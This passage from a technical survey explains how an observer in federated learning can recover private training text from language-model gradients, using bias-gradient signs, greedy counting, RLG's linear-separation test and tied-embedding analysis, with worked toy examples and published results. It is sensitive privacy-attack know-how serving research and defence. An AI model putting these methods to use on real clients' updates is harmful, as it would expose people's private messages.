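The first sum contains the hidden state of every prefix that token $j$ followed. The second is a background that mixes the hidden states of all prefixes. In the toy gradient, the reversed row for "sat" is $(-0.1, 0.6, 0.5)$. Its cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way) is 0.99 with the hidden state after "the cat" and 0.36 with the hidden state after "the". For "cat" the two values are the other way round.

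An observer who has the parameters can run a candidate prefix through the model. If the prefix is correct, this gives exactly the client's hidden state, since a GPT-style model computes it from the prefix alone. Comparing that state with the rows of the gradient then suggests which token came next. Shrikanth and colleagues build sentences one token at a time in this way, after removing the directions that all the rows share to reduce the background. They add a small bonus for continuations to which the language model assigns high probability. In their main test, the full method recovered 100 of 128 sentences. It recovered 48 without the bonus and none without the comparison with the rows.

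### How often each token was predicted

Some output layers add a bias $b_j$, one number per token, to each score. The bias does not multiply the hidden state, so its gradient is simply the sum of the score gradients:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_j} = \sum_t p_t(j) - c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of times token $j$ was the true next token. For the toy text the bias gradient is $(0.2, -0.5, 0.4, -0.5, 0.4)$. A negative entry proves that the token was a true next token, whatever the signs of the hidden states. The negative entries also reveal tokens such as "sat" that the embedding gradient misses. Together the two gradients give the full set {the, cat, sat}. They also show that "the" must start a text, since the model read it but never had to predict it, and that "sat" must end one.

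A positive entry is less informative than a negative one, because the token may still have occurred. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 3% over 100 predictions, the probabilities sum to 3. If "the" occurs only once among the actual tokens, the entry is +2. The sign test therefore tends to miss common tokens that occur less often than the model predicts. These are the least revealing words, and most of them also occur as inputs, so they show up in the embedding gradient.

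An observer who knew the probabilities could compute the count exactly as $c_j = \sum_t p_t(j) - \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial b_j$. *GDBR* (Zhang and Chow, 2024) uses this identity when clients encrypt the gradient of the final layer. It estimates the probabilities from public or dummy data and works out the missing score gradients from the layer before. But the probabilities generally depend on the private text, so the observer needs an approximation.

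Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, provide one for image classifiers with non-negative hidden states. They add up each row of the output gradient and model the total for label $j$ as

$$G_j \approx c_j\, m + s_j$$

The impact $m$ is a negative number that measures how much one occurrence lowers the total, and it is the same for all labels. The offset $s_j$ is the positive contribution of the probabilities that the model gave to label $j$. Their greedy procedure has three steps:

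1. Put every label with a negative total on the list once, and subtract $m$ from its total.
2. Subtract the estimated offset from every total.
3. Put the label with the smallest total on the list, subtract $m$ from that total, and repeat until the list is as long as the number of training examples.

The same steps work on a bias gradient, where the impact is exactly −1 if the loss is a sum. For example, suppose an untrained toy model gives each of its five tokens a probability of 0.2, and the text is "the cat sat the cat". The four predicted tokens are "cat", "sat", "the" and "cat". Each token's probabilities sum to 0.8 over the four predictions, so the bias gradient is $(-0.2, -1.2, 0.8, -0.2, 0.8)$. The first step lists "the", "cat" and "sat" and changes their entries to 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8. The offsets are all equal, so they don't affect the ranking. One place is left on the list and "cat"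 has the smallest entry, so the result is "cat" twice and "the" and "sat" once each, which is correct.

An observer who has only the gradient can estimate $m$ from the negative totals and set the offsets to zero. An observer who also has the model can measure both quantities by passing dummy images through it, and can measure them better with real examples of each class. Wainakh and colleagues tested all three cases on untrained networks, with batches of up to 128 images from four datasets. More than 98% of the inferred labels were correct in every test with real examples, compared with 77% to 100% for the other two variants. The gradient-only variant did better with 100 classes (above 96%) than with 5 (about 75%), because the probability of each class, and hence the neglected offset, shrinks as the number of classes grows. By this argument, the variant should work well on a language model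 with tens of thousands of tokens, except for the few very common tokens that take up much of the probability.

### From image labels to text

In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) adapted the greedy method to text. Most of the paper concerns a server that tampers with the model, but this step needs no tampering. It uses the bias gradient, which removes the need for non-negative hidden states, along with the embedding gradient. On Wikipedia text, they report token frequencies that are more than 99% accurate.

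That figure probably describes favourable conditions, since Fowl and colleagues start from randomly initialised models. Training adjusts each bias until the predicted probabilities of a token add up, on average, to its actual count. In a trained model, the bias gradient of a common token therefore averages about zero, and its value in one batch mainly reflects whether the token was more or less frequent than the model predicted. A rare word is still detectable because its expected count is close to zero. Wainakh and colleagues saw a similar decline in label recovery on handwritten digits. Once the network had reached about 93% accuracy, the gradient-only variant still recovered over 60% of the labels, compared with 32% for random guessing.

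Later work on image classifiers tries to estimate the probabilities more accurately. iLRG (2023) reconstructs them from the output layer, then solves a system of linear equations for the labels. *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) reports that iLRG gets drastically worse as the model's accuracy improves, while the newer RLU works well on both trained and untrained models. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), which introduced RLU, tested it on datasets with at most 200 classes, so how well it works on a full vocabulary is an open question.

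Taking several local steps degrades the counts more than the signs. A token that is never a target has a positive bias gradient at every step, so under plain gradient descent its bias can only fall. If a token's bias has risen by the end of the round, the token was a target in at least one step. The counts, however, depend on probabilities from a different version of the model at each step. When Wainakh and colleagues summed the gradients of ten batches, their success rates dropped to between 55% and 90%. Adam's first step has a similar effect, because it keeps the signs of the gradients but not the sizes needed to estimate the counts.

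Fowl and colleagues note that in BERT-style training, only masked tokens produce negative entries in the bias gradient, since only they contribute to the loss. The embedding gradient can miss these tokens, but the observer can identify them from the bias gradient and take the visible tokens from the embedding gradient.

Many generative models, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, have no output bias. For these models, Fowl and colleagues run the greedy procedure on the lengths of the embedding rows instead, with an extra cutoff where the embeddings are tied. Row lengths give only rough counts, and they don't help with tokens that appear only as targets. To find those tokens when there is no bias, the observer has to recover the signs of the score gradients from the output matrix. RLG does this by testing whether a plane can separate one token's row from all the others.

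## RLG: finding the predicted tokens by linear separation

Dang and colleagues introduced RLG (Revealing Labels from Gradients) in *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training*. RLG can find "cat" and "sat" in the toy gradient even when the hidden states have mixed signs and the model has no output bias. The observer does not need the model's parameters.

The observer receives only a sum of score gradients multiplied by hidden states, and cannot directly undo that multiplication without the hidden states. Each score gradient is negative only at the true next token. RLG therefore checks, for each token in the vocabulary, whether some way of undoing the multiplication would produce a vector whose only negative entry is that token's.

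### Splitting the gradient into two tables

Suppose the update covers $S$ predictions. Let $G$ be a table of the score gradients, with one row per prediction and one column per token, and let $H$ be a table of the hidden states, with one row per prediction. For "the cat sat", these are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & -0.6 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

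Now turn the gradient of the output matrix on its side, so that each token has a column instead of a row, and call the result $M$. It has $d$ rows and $C$ columns, and it is the product of the two tables:

$$M = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right)^{\top} = H^{\top} G$$

The observer can combine the $d$ rows of $M$ using any weights it likes. With a weight vector $u$, token $j$ gets the value

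$$u \cdot M_j = \sum_{t=1}^{S} (u \cdot h_t)\, g_t(j)$$

This is a weighted sum of score gradients, in which prediction $t$ has the weight $u \cdot h_t$. If $u$ has an inner product of 1 with one hidden state and 0 with all the others, the sum equals the score gradient for that hidden state's prediction. In the toy case, $u = (1, 0, 0)$ gives the score gradient after "the", and $u = (0, 1, 0)$ gives the one after "the cat".

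An observer who doesn't know the hidden states can't compute the right $u$, but can search for any $u$ that makes one token negative and all the others positive. Each column of $M$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and the observer looks for a plane through the origin that separates one point from the rest.

### Why a predicted token always passes

Suppose token $j$ is the true next token at position $t$, and the $S$ hidden states are linearly independent. Then some vector $u$ has $u \cdot h_t = 1$ and $u \cdot h_s = 0$ for every other position $s$, because inner products with linearly independent vectors can be chosen freely. With this $u$, each token's value is its entry in $g_t$, which is negative for $j$ and positive for every other token, so the plane perpendicular to $u$ separates $j$ from the rest.

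The proof relies on the sign pattern of the score gradients and requires the hidden states to be linearly independent, which is possible only if $S$ is at most $d$. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* lists RLG among the methods that label smoothing and mixup defeat, because it depends on that sign pattern. The proof doesn't depend on the signs of the hidden states, and it applies equally to trained and untrained models as long as the arithmetic is exact.

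### Rank, singular values and the linear program

RLG does not run this search on $M$ itself. If the hidden states are linearly independent and so are the score gradients, the rank of $M$ is $S$, so the observer learns how many predictions the client trained on. For a next-token model, this count equals the number of tokens in the batch minus the number of texts. The toy gradient has rank 2.

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix routine, then factors $M$ as $P \Sigma Q$. Here $P$ has $S$ perpendicular columns of length 1, $\Sigma$ is a diagonal table of $S$ positive numbers (the singular values), and $Q$ has $S$ rows and one column per token. Comparing the two factorisations of $M$ gives

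$$Q = A\,G, \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1} P^{\top} H^{\top}$$

The $S$ by $S$ matrix $A$ must be invertible, because $Q$ has rank $S$ and a matrix of lower rank could not produce it. So each column of $Q$ is the corresponding column of $G$ in different coordinates. If a vector $r$ separates a token's column in $G$, then $(A^{-1})^{\top} r$ separates it in $Q$, because it gives each token the same value there as $r$ gives in $G$. The observer can therefore test the columns of $Q$, which have only $S$ coordinates instead of $d$.

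For each token $j$, the test is a linear program, a problem that standard solvers handle by finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or establishing that none exist:

$$\text{find } r \text{ such that} \quad r \cdot q_j \le -1 \quad \text{and} \quad r \cdot q_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \ne j$$

Using −1 and 1 as the bounds instead of 0 rules out the trivial solution $r = 0$. It rules out no separating direction, because any separating $r$ can be scaled up to satisfy the inequalities. RLG returns every token for which a solution exists.

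### The toy case in two dimensions

With two predictions, the plane is a line through the origin in two dimensions. The table gives each token's column in $G$ and in $Q$ (rounded to two decimal places), and its inner products with two choices of $r$.

| Token | Column of $G$ | Column of $Q$ | $r = (1, 1)$ | $r = (1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.22, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| cat | (−0.6, 0.1) | (−0.54, −0.68) | −1.22 | 0.14 |
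| dog | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.43, 0.19) | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| sat | (0.1, −0.6) | (−0.54, 0.68) | 0.14 | −1.22 |
| ran | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.43, −0.19) | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The signs in $Q$ alone don't identify the predicted tokens, since "ran" has a negative entry too. But $r = (1, 1)$ makes only "cat" negative and $r = (1, -1)$ makes only "sat" negative, so both pass the separation test.

The other three tokens fail, whatever $r$ the observer tries. In the coordinates of $G$, the columns satisfy

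$$\text{cat} + \text{sat} + 5 \times \text{the} = (0, 0)$$

The inner products of $r$ with these three columns must then also cancel, so they can't all be positive, as the tests for "dog" and "ran" both require. The test for "the" fails because 4 × cat + 4 × sat + 5 × dog + 5 × ran is also zero. RLG reports {cat, sat}, with precision and recall of 1.

The sign rule for batches fails when the second coordinate of the hidden states changes sign. RLG still gives the same answer, because flipping the sign of a row of $M$ changes $P$ but not $Q$.

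### Absent tokens that pass

Every predicted token passes the test, but passing does not prove that a token was predicted. The proof uses a $u$ that isolates one prediction, while the linear program accepts any $r$, including one that subtracts one prediction's score gradient from another's.

For example, take a batch of two short texts, "the cat" and "sat cat". The hidden state after "the" is $(1, 0, 1)$ as before. Suppose the one after "sat" is $(-1, 0, 0)$, for which the toy output matrix gives probabilities of about (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2). The only token predicted is "cat", and the score gradients are

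$$g_1 = (0.1, -0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), \qquad g_2 = (0.3, -0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2)$$

The combination $-5 g_1 + 3 g_2$ is $(0.4, 0.3, -1.2, 0.4, 0.1)$, so "dog" passes the separation test although it is not in the batch. This happens because the model gave "dog" a higher probability after "the" than after "sat", and gave the other absent tokens a higher probability after "sat". RLG would report {cat, dog}.

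A larger vocabulary makes such accidents rarer, since every additional token adds an inequality that $r$ must satisfy. More predictions make them more likely, because $r$ has more adjustable coordinates. In the extreme case, $S = C - 1$, every token can pass the test. The entries of each score gradient sum to zero, so the columns of $G$ add up to the zero vector. If that is the only linear relation among the columns, some $r$ gives any chosen column the value $-(C-1)$ and every other column the value 1, so the test can't identify which tokens were predicted. In practice, $S$ must therefore be much smaller than $C$. A yes-or-no classifier, with $C = 2$, reaches the extreme case with one example.

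The signs of the bias gradient, by contrast, can miss a class that occurs but never indicate an absent one. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) also derives this for clients that train only the final layer on top of a pretrained network. An observer with both gradients therefore has a lower and an upper bound on the set of predicted tokens. In the example, the bias gradient is the sum of the two score gradients, $(0.4, -1.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3)$. Its only negative entry proves that "cat" was predicted, but the signs don't show whether "dog" was. When the two methods return the same set, the observer knows that the set is complete and correct.

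Even when RLG is correct, it recovers only the set of target tokens, without their counts. "Cat" was the target twice in this batch, but RLG's output includes it only once. Earlier analytical methods identified only which classes were present, so *Instance-wise Batch Label Restoration via Gradients in Federated Learning* introduced iLRG to recover how many examples each class had.

### Predicted tokens that fail

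The proof requires independent hidden states, and repeated text can violate this condition. In a GPT-style model, two texts that begin the same way produce identical hidden states until they diverge. If the batch is "the cat" and "the dog", both predictions have the hidden state $(1, 0, 1)$, and the gradient contains only the sum of their score gradients, $(0.2, -0.2, -0.4, 0.2, 0.2)$. The rank is therefore 1 despite the two predictions. "Cat" and "dog" are always on the same side of any line, so no line can separate either one from all the other tokens, and RLG reports no tokens.

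This matters for language models because software often puts the same start token in front of every text. The model then predicts the first word of every text from the same hidden state, and RLG may miss a word that occurs only there, such as a name at the start of a message. The embedding gradient usually reveals such a word, since the first word is also an input that the model uses to predict the second. Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets values inside the model to zero, also removes the problem, because it makes the repeated hidden states differ.

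### How large a batch can be

Together, the two conditions require $S$ to be smaller than both $d$ and $C$. An image classifier may have more hidden dimensions than classes, so either limit can apply. In a language model, the vocabulary (128,256 tokens in LLaMA-3.1, for example) is far larger than the hidden dimension, so only $d$ limits $S$.

Each text of $n$ tokens uses $n - 1$ of the available dimensions. The table shows the largest batches that stay under the limit for three models with separate embedding and output matrices.

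| Model | Hidden dimension | Texts of 16 tokens | Texts of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 51 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,096 | 273 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 546 | 16 |

So the attack can work on a single gradient from a small batch, particularly on a large model. It can't work on an update from a client that trained on hundreds of long documents, or on the average over many clients that another participant sees. Shrikanth and colleagues could recover sentences from a batch above the limit because their comparison of prefixes with the rows of the output gradient doesn't require independent hidden states, though it does require the parameters.

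Beyond the limit, there may be no $u$ that isolates a given prediction, so its token may fail the separation test. The rank of $M$ also cannot exceed $d$, so it no longer gives the number of predictions. An observer who finds a rank equal to $d$ can tell that the batch was probably too large. *DAGER*, which applies a rank-based test to the attention layers, shows how abruptly such a method can fail. On GPT-2, its score for recovered words fell from 98.0 out of 100 with 32 film reviews to 2.8 with 64.

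### Results on images and speech

Dang and colleagues tested RLG on image classifiers and on speech recognition. They did not test it on a text language model.

The image experiments used ImageNet batches of 10, 50 and 100 photographs and two networks with 1,000 classes, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0. Each photograph is one prediction, so $S$ was at most 100, well below the number of classes and the hidden dimension of either network (2,048 for ResNet50 and 1,280 for EfficientNetB0). RLG worked on both networks, including EfficientNetB0, where the sign rule had failed. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* also reports that RLG outperformed the earlier rule of Yin and colleagues.

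Speech recognition is much closer to text, because the model predicts a transcript in word pieces from a vocabulary of 16,000 and, for each piece, assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, as a language model does for the next token. The test data were 402 utterances from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. RLG recovered the exact set of word pieces for 98.8% of the utterances on an untrained model and for 93.3% after 10,000 training steps.

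These are strong results for a measure that counts a whole utterance as a failure if even one piece out of 16,000 is missing or extra. They also show that pieces rarely pass the separation test by accident when an utterance has few predictions and the vocabulary is large.

Numerical precision probably explains much of the decline with training. Rounding errors turn the zero singular values into tiny positive ones, so an observer has to ignore values below some threshold. An untrained model gives the right token almost no probability, so the entry for that token in the score gradient is close to −1. If a trained model gives it a probability of 0.999, the entry is −0.001 and all the positive entries together add up to only 0.001. The prediction's contribution to the gradient is then about a thousand times smaller. It may fall below the threshold, in which case RLG underestimates $S$ and can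 lose the token. The tokens most at risk are the easiest for the model to predict, and these tend to be the least revealing.

### Several local steps

RLG copes badly with clients that take several training steps before reporting. After eight local steps the exact-match rate was only 0.160.

In principle, the algebra carries over to several steps of plain gradient descent, because the update is still a sum of hidden states times score gradients, now over all the predictions in all the steps. If each step uses new data, $S$ is the total number of predictions, and the limit set by $d$ applies to that total. If the client trains on the same text repeatedly, each prefix produces a slightly different hidden state at every step because the parameters have moved, so eight steps give eight nearly parallel vectors instead of one. If the vectors were exactly parallel, the score gradients for the same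 prediction would add up and keep their signs. The small differences instead create additional singular values that are neither clearly zero nor clearly nonzero, which makes it hard to choose the right number of rows for $Q$. Defences that round or drop gradient entries, such as Sign-SGD and GradDrop, also disturb the rank.

An observer may recover most of the words even when the exact-match rate is 0.160. If an utterance has ten distinct pieces and RLG gets each one right 83% of the time, independently, it recovers the full set in about 16% of cases. Recovering pieces at that 83% rate would still be a serious leak if the observer were looking for a particular name.

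### Running time

A vocabulary of 16,000 pieces requires 16,000 linear programs, each with about 16,000 inequalities. RLG first applies a faster screening step so that it doesn't have to solve all of them in full. With this step, the attack takes less than five minutes on a CPU.

An observer can screen tokens without losing any predicted one, for instance by first testing each token against only a few hundred others. If no plane separates a token from those, none can separate it from the whole vocabulary, so the observer can discard it. Tokens that pass go on to the full test. In a text model, the observer could also start from the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient, which would leave only the last token of each text to find.

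The amount of computation grows quickly with the vocabulary. Moving from 16,000 pieces to the 128,256 tokens of LLaMA-3.1 multiplies both the number of programs and the number of inequalities in each by about eight, which gives about 64 times as many inequalities in total before screening. The programs are independent, so an observer can spread them over many processors. A server that attacks selected updates offline could probably do this much computation.

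### What is known about text models

Nobody appears to have published a test of RLG on a text language model. The speech results suggest it would work on short texts, since the output layers have the same form. Longer texts would increase $S$, and fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already predicts many tokens confidently, which would make the numerical problems worse.

In the closest experiment, Suliman and Leith extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard app and trained it on text messages. They did not use RLG, because the model has an output bias and they could read the typed words from the signs of the bias gradient. When they trained on the sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six entries marked typed words, one for each word, and all six had a size between 0.99 and 1. The model had therefore given each of these words a total probability of less than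 1%.

They then used datasets of 16 to 256 four-word sentences and scored the recovered words by F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 stayed high regardless of the dataset's size or how long the client trained. It could not reach 1 because some words were outside the model's 9,502-word vocabulary and appeared only as a generic unknown-word token.

RLG could not have matched this. Gboard's hidden dimension is 96, and 256 four-word sentences contain at least 768 predictions, eight times as many. Only the smallest dataset would have met RLG's condition. When a model has an output bias, reading the signs is simpler and less sensitive to batch size and local training. RLG is mainly useful for models without an output bias, which include most current large language models.

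Later attacks on language models have had less need for RLG. *FedSpy-LLM* reconstructs the input text, and when the model is learning to predict the next word, it uses each next token in the reconstruction as the target, so it needs no separate step to recover the targets. When the client instead fine-tunes a classifier, for instance to judge the sentiment of a review, RLG could reveal at most the classes in the batch, not the words.

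If a text model has separate embedding and output matrices, RLG can recover the final tokens that the embedding gradient misses. It can also recover words from a client that keeps the embedding matrix fixed and trains the output matrix. But RLG needs the gradient of the output matrix on its own, and a client training a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, sends only the sum of that gradient and the embedding gradient.

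## Models that use one matrix for input and output

Small models are the most likely to have tied embeddings, because the embedding matrix makes up a larger share of their parameters. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate how many parameters the Pythia models, which use two separate matrices, would save by sharing one. In the smallest model, the two matrices contain 73% of the parameters, and sharing one would reduce the total from 70.4 million to 44.7 million. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they contain only 9%.

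| Family | One shared matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, Gemma | yes | – |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |
| Llama 3 | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | 8B and above |
| OLMo | first 1B release (February 2024) | second 1B release (July 2024), OLMo 2 and 3 |
| Pythia, DeepSeek-V3 | – | yes |

Most of these entries come from Lopardo and colleagues. Meta's model card lists shared embeddings for the two small Llama 3.2 models. Shrikanth and colleagues point out that small tied models are the ones clients are most likely to train on their own devices, so a phone deployment will often use a tied model. Hospitals that jointly fine-tune a model of 8 billion parameters or more will usually have separate matrices, in which case the exact zero pattern in the embedding gradient holds.

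### The sum of the two gradients

When one matrix $W$ does both jobs, automatic differentiation adds the two gradients together, and the client sends only the total. The row for token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_v} = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i = v} \delta_i \;+\; \sum_t \big(p_t(v) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = v]\big)\, h_t$$

The first sum is the embedding part, which is zero for any token not in the input. The second is the output part, which has a term for every prediction. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the output part makes practically every row non-zero, and the non-zero rows no longer identify the tokens in the text.

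Suppose the toy model used one matrix for input and output, and both gradient blocks for "the cat sat" kept their earlier values. The table gives the length (norm) of each row in the sum of the two blocks.

| Token | Role in the text | Embedding part | Output part | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | input only | (0.2, −0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| cat | input and target | (−0.3, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.1, −0.5) | (−0.9, 0.5, −0.4) | 1.10 |
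| dog | absent | (0, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.51 |
| sat | target only | (0, 0, 0) | (0.1, −0.6, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.6, −0.5) | 0.79 |
| ran | absent | (0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.51 |

If an observer ranks the tokens by row length, "cat" and "sat" come first, but "dog" and "ran", which are not in the text, rank above "the", which is. No length cut-off therefore separates the tokens in the text from those that are not. The observer can report only "cat" and "sat", with a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, or lower the cut-off to include "the" and report the whole vocabulary.

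The sum reveals "sat", which the embedding gradient alone does not. Most tokens are both inputs and targets, so both parts contribute to their rows. The observer depends on the embedding part for tokens that occur only at the start of a text, like "the" here, and for tokens whose output part is almost zero because the model predicted them with near certainty.

The input part of the shared matrix's gradient is usually smaller than the output part, at least early in training. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the two parts separately for the first 1,000 steps. The output part accounted for about 70% of the total gradient norm. They separated the parts with hooks, small functions that run inside the training code and log values. A client could do the same, but an observer receives only the sum of the two parts.

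Tying does not affect an output bias, because the embedding lookup never uses it. In tied models that have an output bias, such as BERT, the signs of the bias gradient still identify the predicted tokens.

### Why a large vocabulary helps

The row of an absent token is $\sum_t p_t(v)\,h_t$. Its length is at most the length of the longest hidden state times $\sum_t p_t(v)$, the expected number of occurrences of $v$ under the model. The expected counts of all tokens in the vocabulary add up to the number of predictions. The toy model spreads two predictions over five tokens, an average of 0.4 each. A batch with 300 predictions on GPT-2 spreads them over 50,257 tokens, an average of 0.006. A token that occurs once as a target with low predicted probability contributes a vector about as long as one hidden state, more than a hundred times the average background.

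Some values are much larger than the average. A trained model gives most of its probability to a few plausible words, so an absent word that would have fitted the text well, such as "dog" after "the", can have a longer row than a word that occurs in the text but contributed little. The background also grows with the batch, because every prediction adds to every row, while a rare word that occurs once contributes only once. With 14,000 predictions, the average expected count on GPT-2 is already 0.28.

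### Cutting off the short rows

Fowl and colleagues keep the tokens whose rows are unusually long. Row lengths vary by orders of magnitude, so they work with logarithms. Their procedure also estimates how often each token occurred:

1. Compute the length $n_v$ of every row, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $\log n_v$ over the vocabulary.
2. Keep every token with $\log n_v > \mu + 1.5\,\sigma$, and list it once.
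3. Fill the rest of the list, up to the number of tokens in the batch, with the greedy procedure of Wainakh and colleagues, each time choosing the longest remaining row. One occurrence counts as the total length of the kept rows divided by the number of tokens in the batch.

The published pseudocode picks the smallest remaining length in step 3, which would assign all the remaining occurrences to a single token. This is probably a mistake carried over from the version for bias gradients, where the most frequent tokens have the most negative entries.

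In a GPT-2 gradient from 13,824 tokens of Wikipedia text, every row was non-zero, but a histogram clearly separated the rows of tokens that occurred in the text from the rest. The procedure got 93.1% of tokens right counting repeats, and 97.1% of distinct tokens. These accuracy figures don't show how many errors were absent tokens that passed the cut-off.

The cut-off depends on how row lengths are spread over the vocabulary, so it works poorly for small batches. If the log row lengths of absent tokens were normally distributed, about 6.7% would lie more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean whatever the client typed, which is about 3,400 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A batch of 13,824 Wikipedia tokens probably contains a few thousand distinct ones, so the cut-off returns about the right number. For one short message, it would return thousands of wrong tokens. Fowl and colleagues leave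 the factor of 1.5 adjustable, and an observer would have to raise it for smaller batches.

The test is also easier on the randomly initialised models they start from. Such a model spreads its probability fairly evenly, so the rows of absent tokens all have similar lengths. A pretrained model assigns much higher probability to some absent tokens than to others, so the lengths of their rows vary more.

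### Solving for the input tokens

Shrikanth and colleagues propose to check the long rows against a different gradient, one to which the output matrix adds no row for every token. They use the MLP of the first transformer layer, the part that processes each position separately. In models with parallel-residual layers, such as Pythia and GPT-J, attention and the MLP read the layer's input side by side. The first MLP then sees only the token's own embedding, before attention has mixed in any other position. The vector $a_v$ that enters the MLP's last weight matrix is therefore the same at every occurrence of token $v$, and an observer with the parameters can compute it for every token. The gradient of that weight matrix is

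$$G_{\text{mlp}} = \sum_v d_v\, a_v^{\top}, \qquad d_v = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i^{(1)}}$$

where $h_i^{(1)}$ is the first layer's output at position $i$. For a token that the model did not read, the second sum has no terms and $d_v$ is zero, as in the untied embedding gradient. The observer sees only the total $G_{\text{mlp}}$, but it knows every $a_v$, so it can look for the vectors $d_v$ that reproduce the total with the smallest squared error.

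This least-squares problem has a unique solution only if the vectors $a_v$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more candidate tokens than $a_v$ has coordinates. This rules out solving for the whole vocabulary at once. Shrikanth and colleagues instead solve for the $K$ tokens whose rows in the shared matrix's gradient have the largest norms, then drop every token whose $d_v$ is near zero.

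They report one measurement of token recovery on a tied model, GPT-2 with $K = 4{,}096$. The method found 875 of 906 reference tokens, a recall of 0.97, with a precision of 0.21. They attribute the low precision to the size of the shortlist. Since 875 is 21% of 4,096, the attack must have reported nearly the entire shortlist, and the least-squares step must have removed almost nothing.

There are two reasons to expect that on GPT-2. First, its layers are sequential, so the first MLP receives each embedding after attention has added information from other positions, and $a_v$ is no longer the same at every occurrence. Second, GPT-2's MLP has 3,072 coordinates, fewer than the 4,096 candidates, so the solution would not be unique even in a parallel model of that width. The parallel-residual models in the paper's experiments all have separate input and output matrices, so the experiments do not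 test the solve on the kind of tied model it suits.

The GPT-2 figures do measure the ranking by row length, which works well. The shortlist of 4,096 tokens covers 8% of the vocabulary, and a random selection of that size would include about 74 of the 906. The recall is slightly higher than the 0.94 on Pythia-160M, probably because the shared matrix also shows tokens that occur only at the end of a text.

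The long shortlist is harder to turn into sentences. A reduced version of the attack recovered 1 of 128 film-review sentences on GPT-2, while the full version recovered 100 on Pythia-160M in the same setting. Shrikanth and colleagues caution against attributing the gap to tied embeddings alone, because GPT-2 also has a different layer structure and they had to switch off the parts of the attack that use the MLP gradient.

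Adam hinders attacks on tied models more than attacks on untied ones. Its first step makes nearly all rows of the update the same length, and a tied matrix has no zero rows that the observer could use instead.

### FILM's perfect token sets on GPT-2

Gupta and colleagues tested FILM only on GPT-2, and their equations use one matrix $W$ for both input and output. They read the token set from the non-zero rows of the word-embedding gradient and report a precision and recall of 1.00 at a batch size of 16 without a defence. This rule could not reach that precision on the gradient a client with a tied model would send, because Fowl and colleagues found that every row of that gradient is non-zero. The rule would return all 50,257 tokens, while a batch of 16 sentences with fewer than 40 tokens each has at most 624 distinct tokens, so precision could hardly exceed 0.01.

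The reported figures match what the embedding part alone would give. Gupta and colleagues' test for gradients with added noise also supports this, because it treats the rows of absent tokens as pure noise. The embedding part misses tokens that occur only at the end of a sentence, but if the full stop is the only such token, it misses one token out of a few hundred, and recall still rounds to 1.00.

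The researchers could have obtained such a result by logging the embedding part separately, as Lopardo and colleagues did, by giving the model a separate copy of the matrix for its output, or by taking the token set directly from the text of the batch, on the assumption that the gradient would reveal it. The paper does not mention tied embeddings or explain how the researchers separated the two parts. The README that Gupta and colleagues published with their code explains how to run the beam search and the reordering of sentences, but it doesn't describe how to get a token set from a gradient. The beam search starts from a prepared data file and by default uses the pretrained GPT-2 from Hugging Face.

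An observer of a tied gradient can recover the exact set of input tokens if the batch is small. The row of any token that was not an input is a combination of the hidden states. If there are fewer predictions than hidden dimensions, all these rows lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are predictions, and any row outside it must belong to an input token. Most of the vocabulary is absent from a small batch, so the observer can find the subspace from the rows themselves. In the toy gradient, the rows for "dog" and "ran" determine a plane, and the row for "the" lies outside it. The row for "cat", which was also an input, happens to lie in the plane. This can occur with three round coordinates but practically never with 768. Gupta and colleagues' batches of 16 sentences have at most about 600 predictions, fewer than GPT-2's 768 hidden dimensions, so this test could work there in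 principle, although rounding errors would make it less exact. They describe a different test, and this one would fail on their largest batches, of 128 sentences.

FILM's token figures are therefore best read as results for a model with separate input and output matrices. An observer who used only row lengths on a real GPT-2 client's gradient would begin the sentence search with a longer list containing many wrong tokens.

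## FILM: from a set of tokens to sentences

The token set does not include word order. FILM (Federated Inversion Attack for Language Models) gets the order from the model that the client is training. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens, so an observer who has the parameters can search for a high-probability sequence that uses only tokens from the set. The attack reads the token set from the embedding gradient, builds one sentence from it, and then rearranges that sentence.

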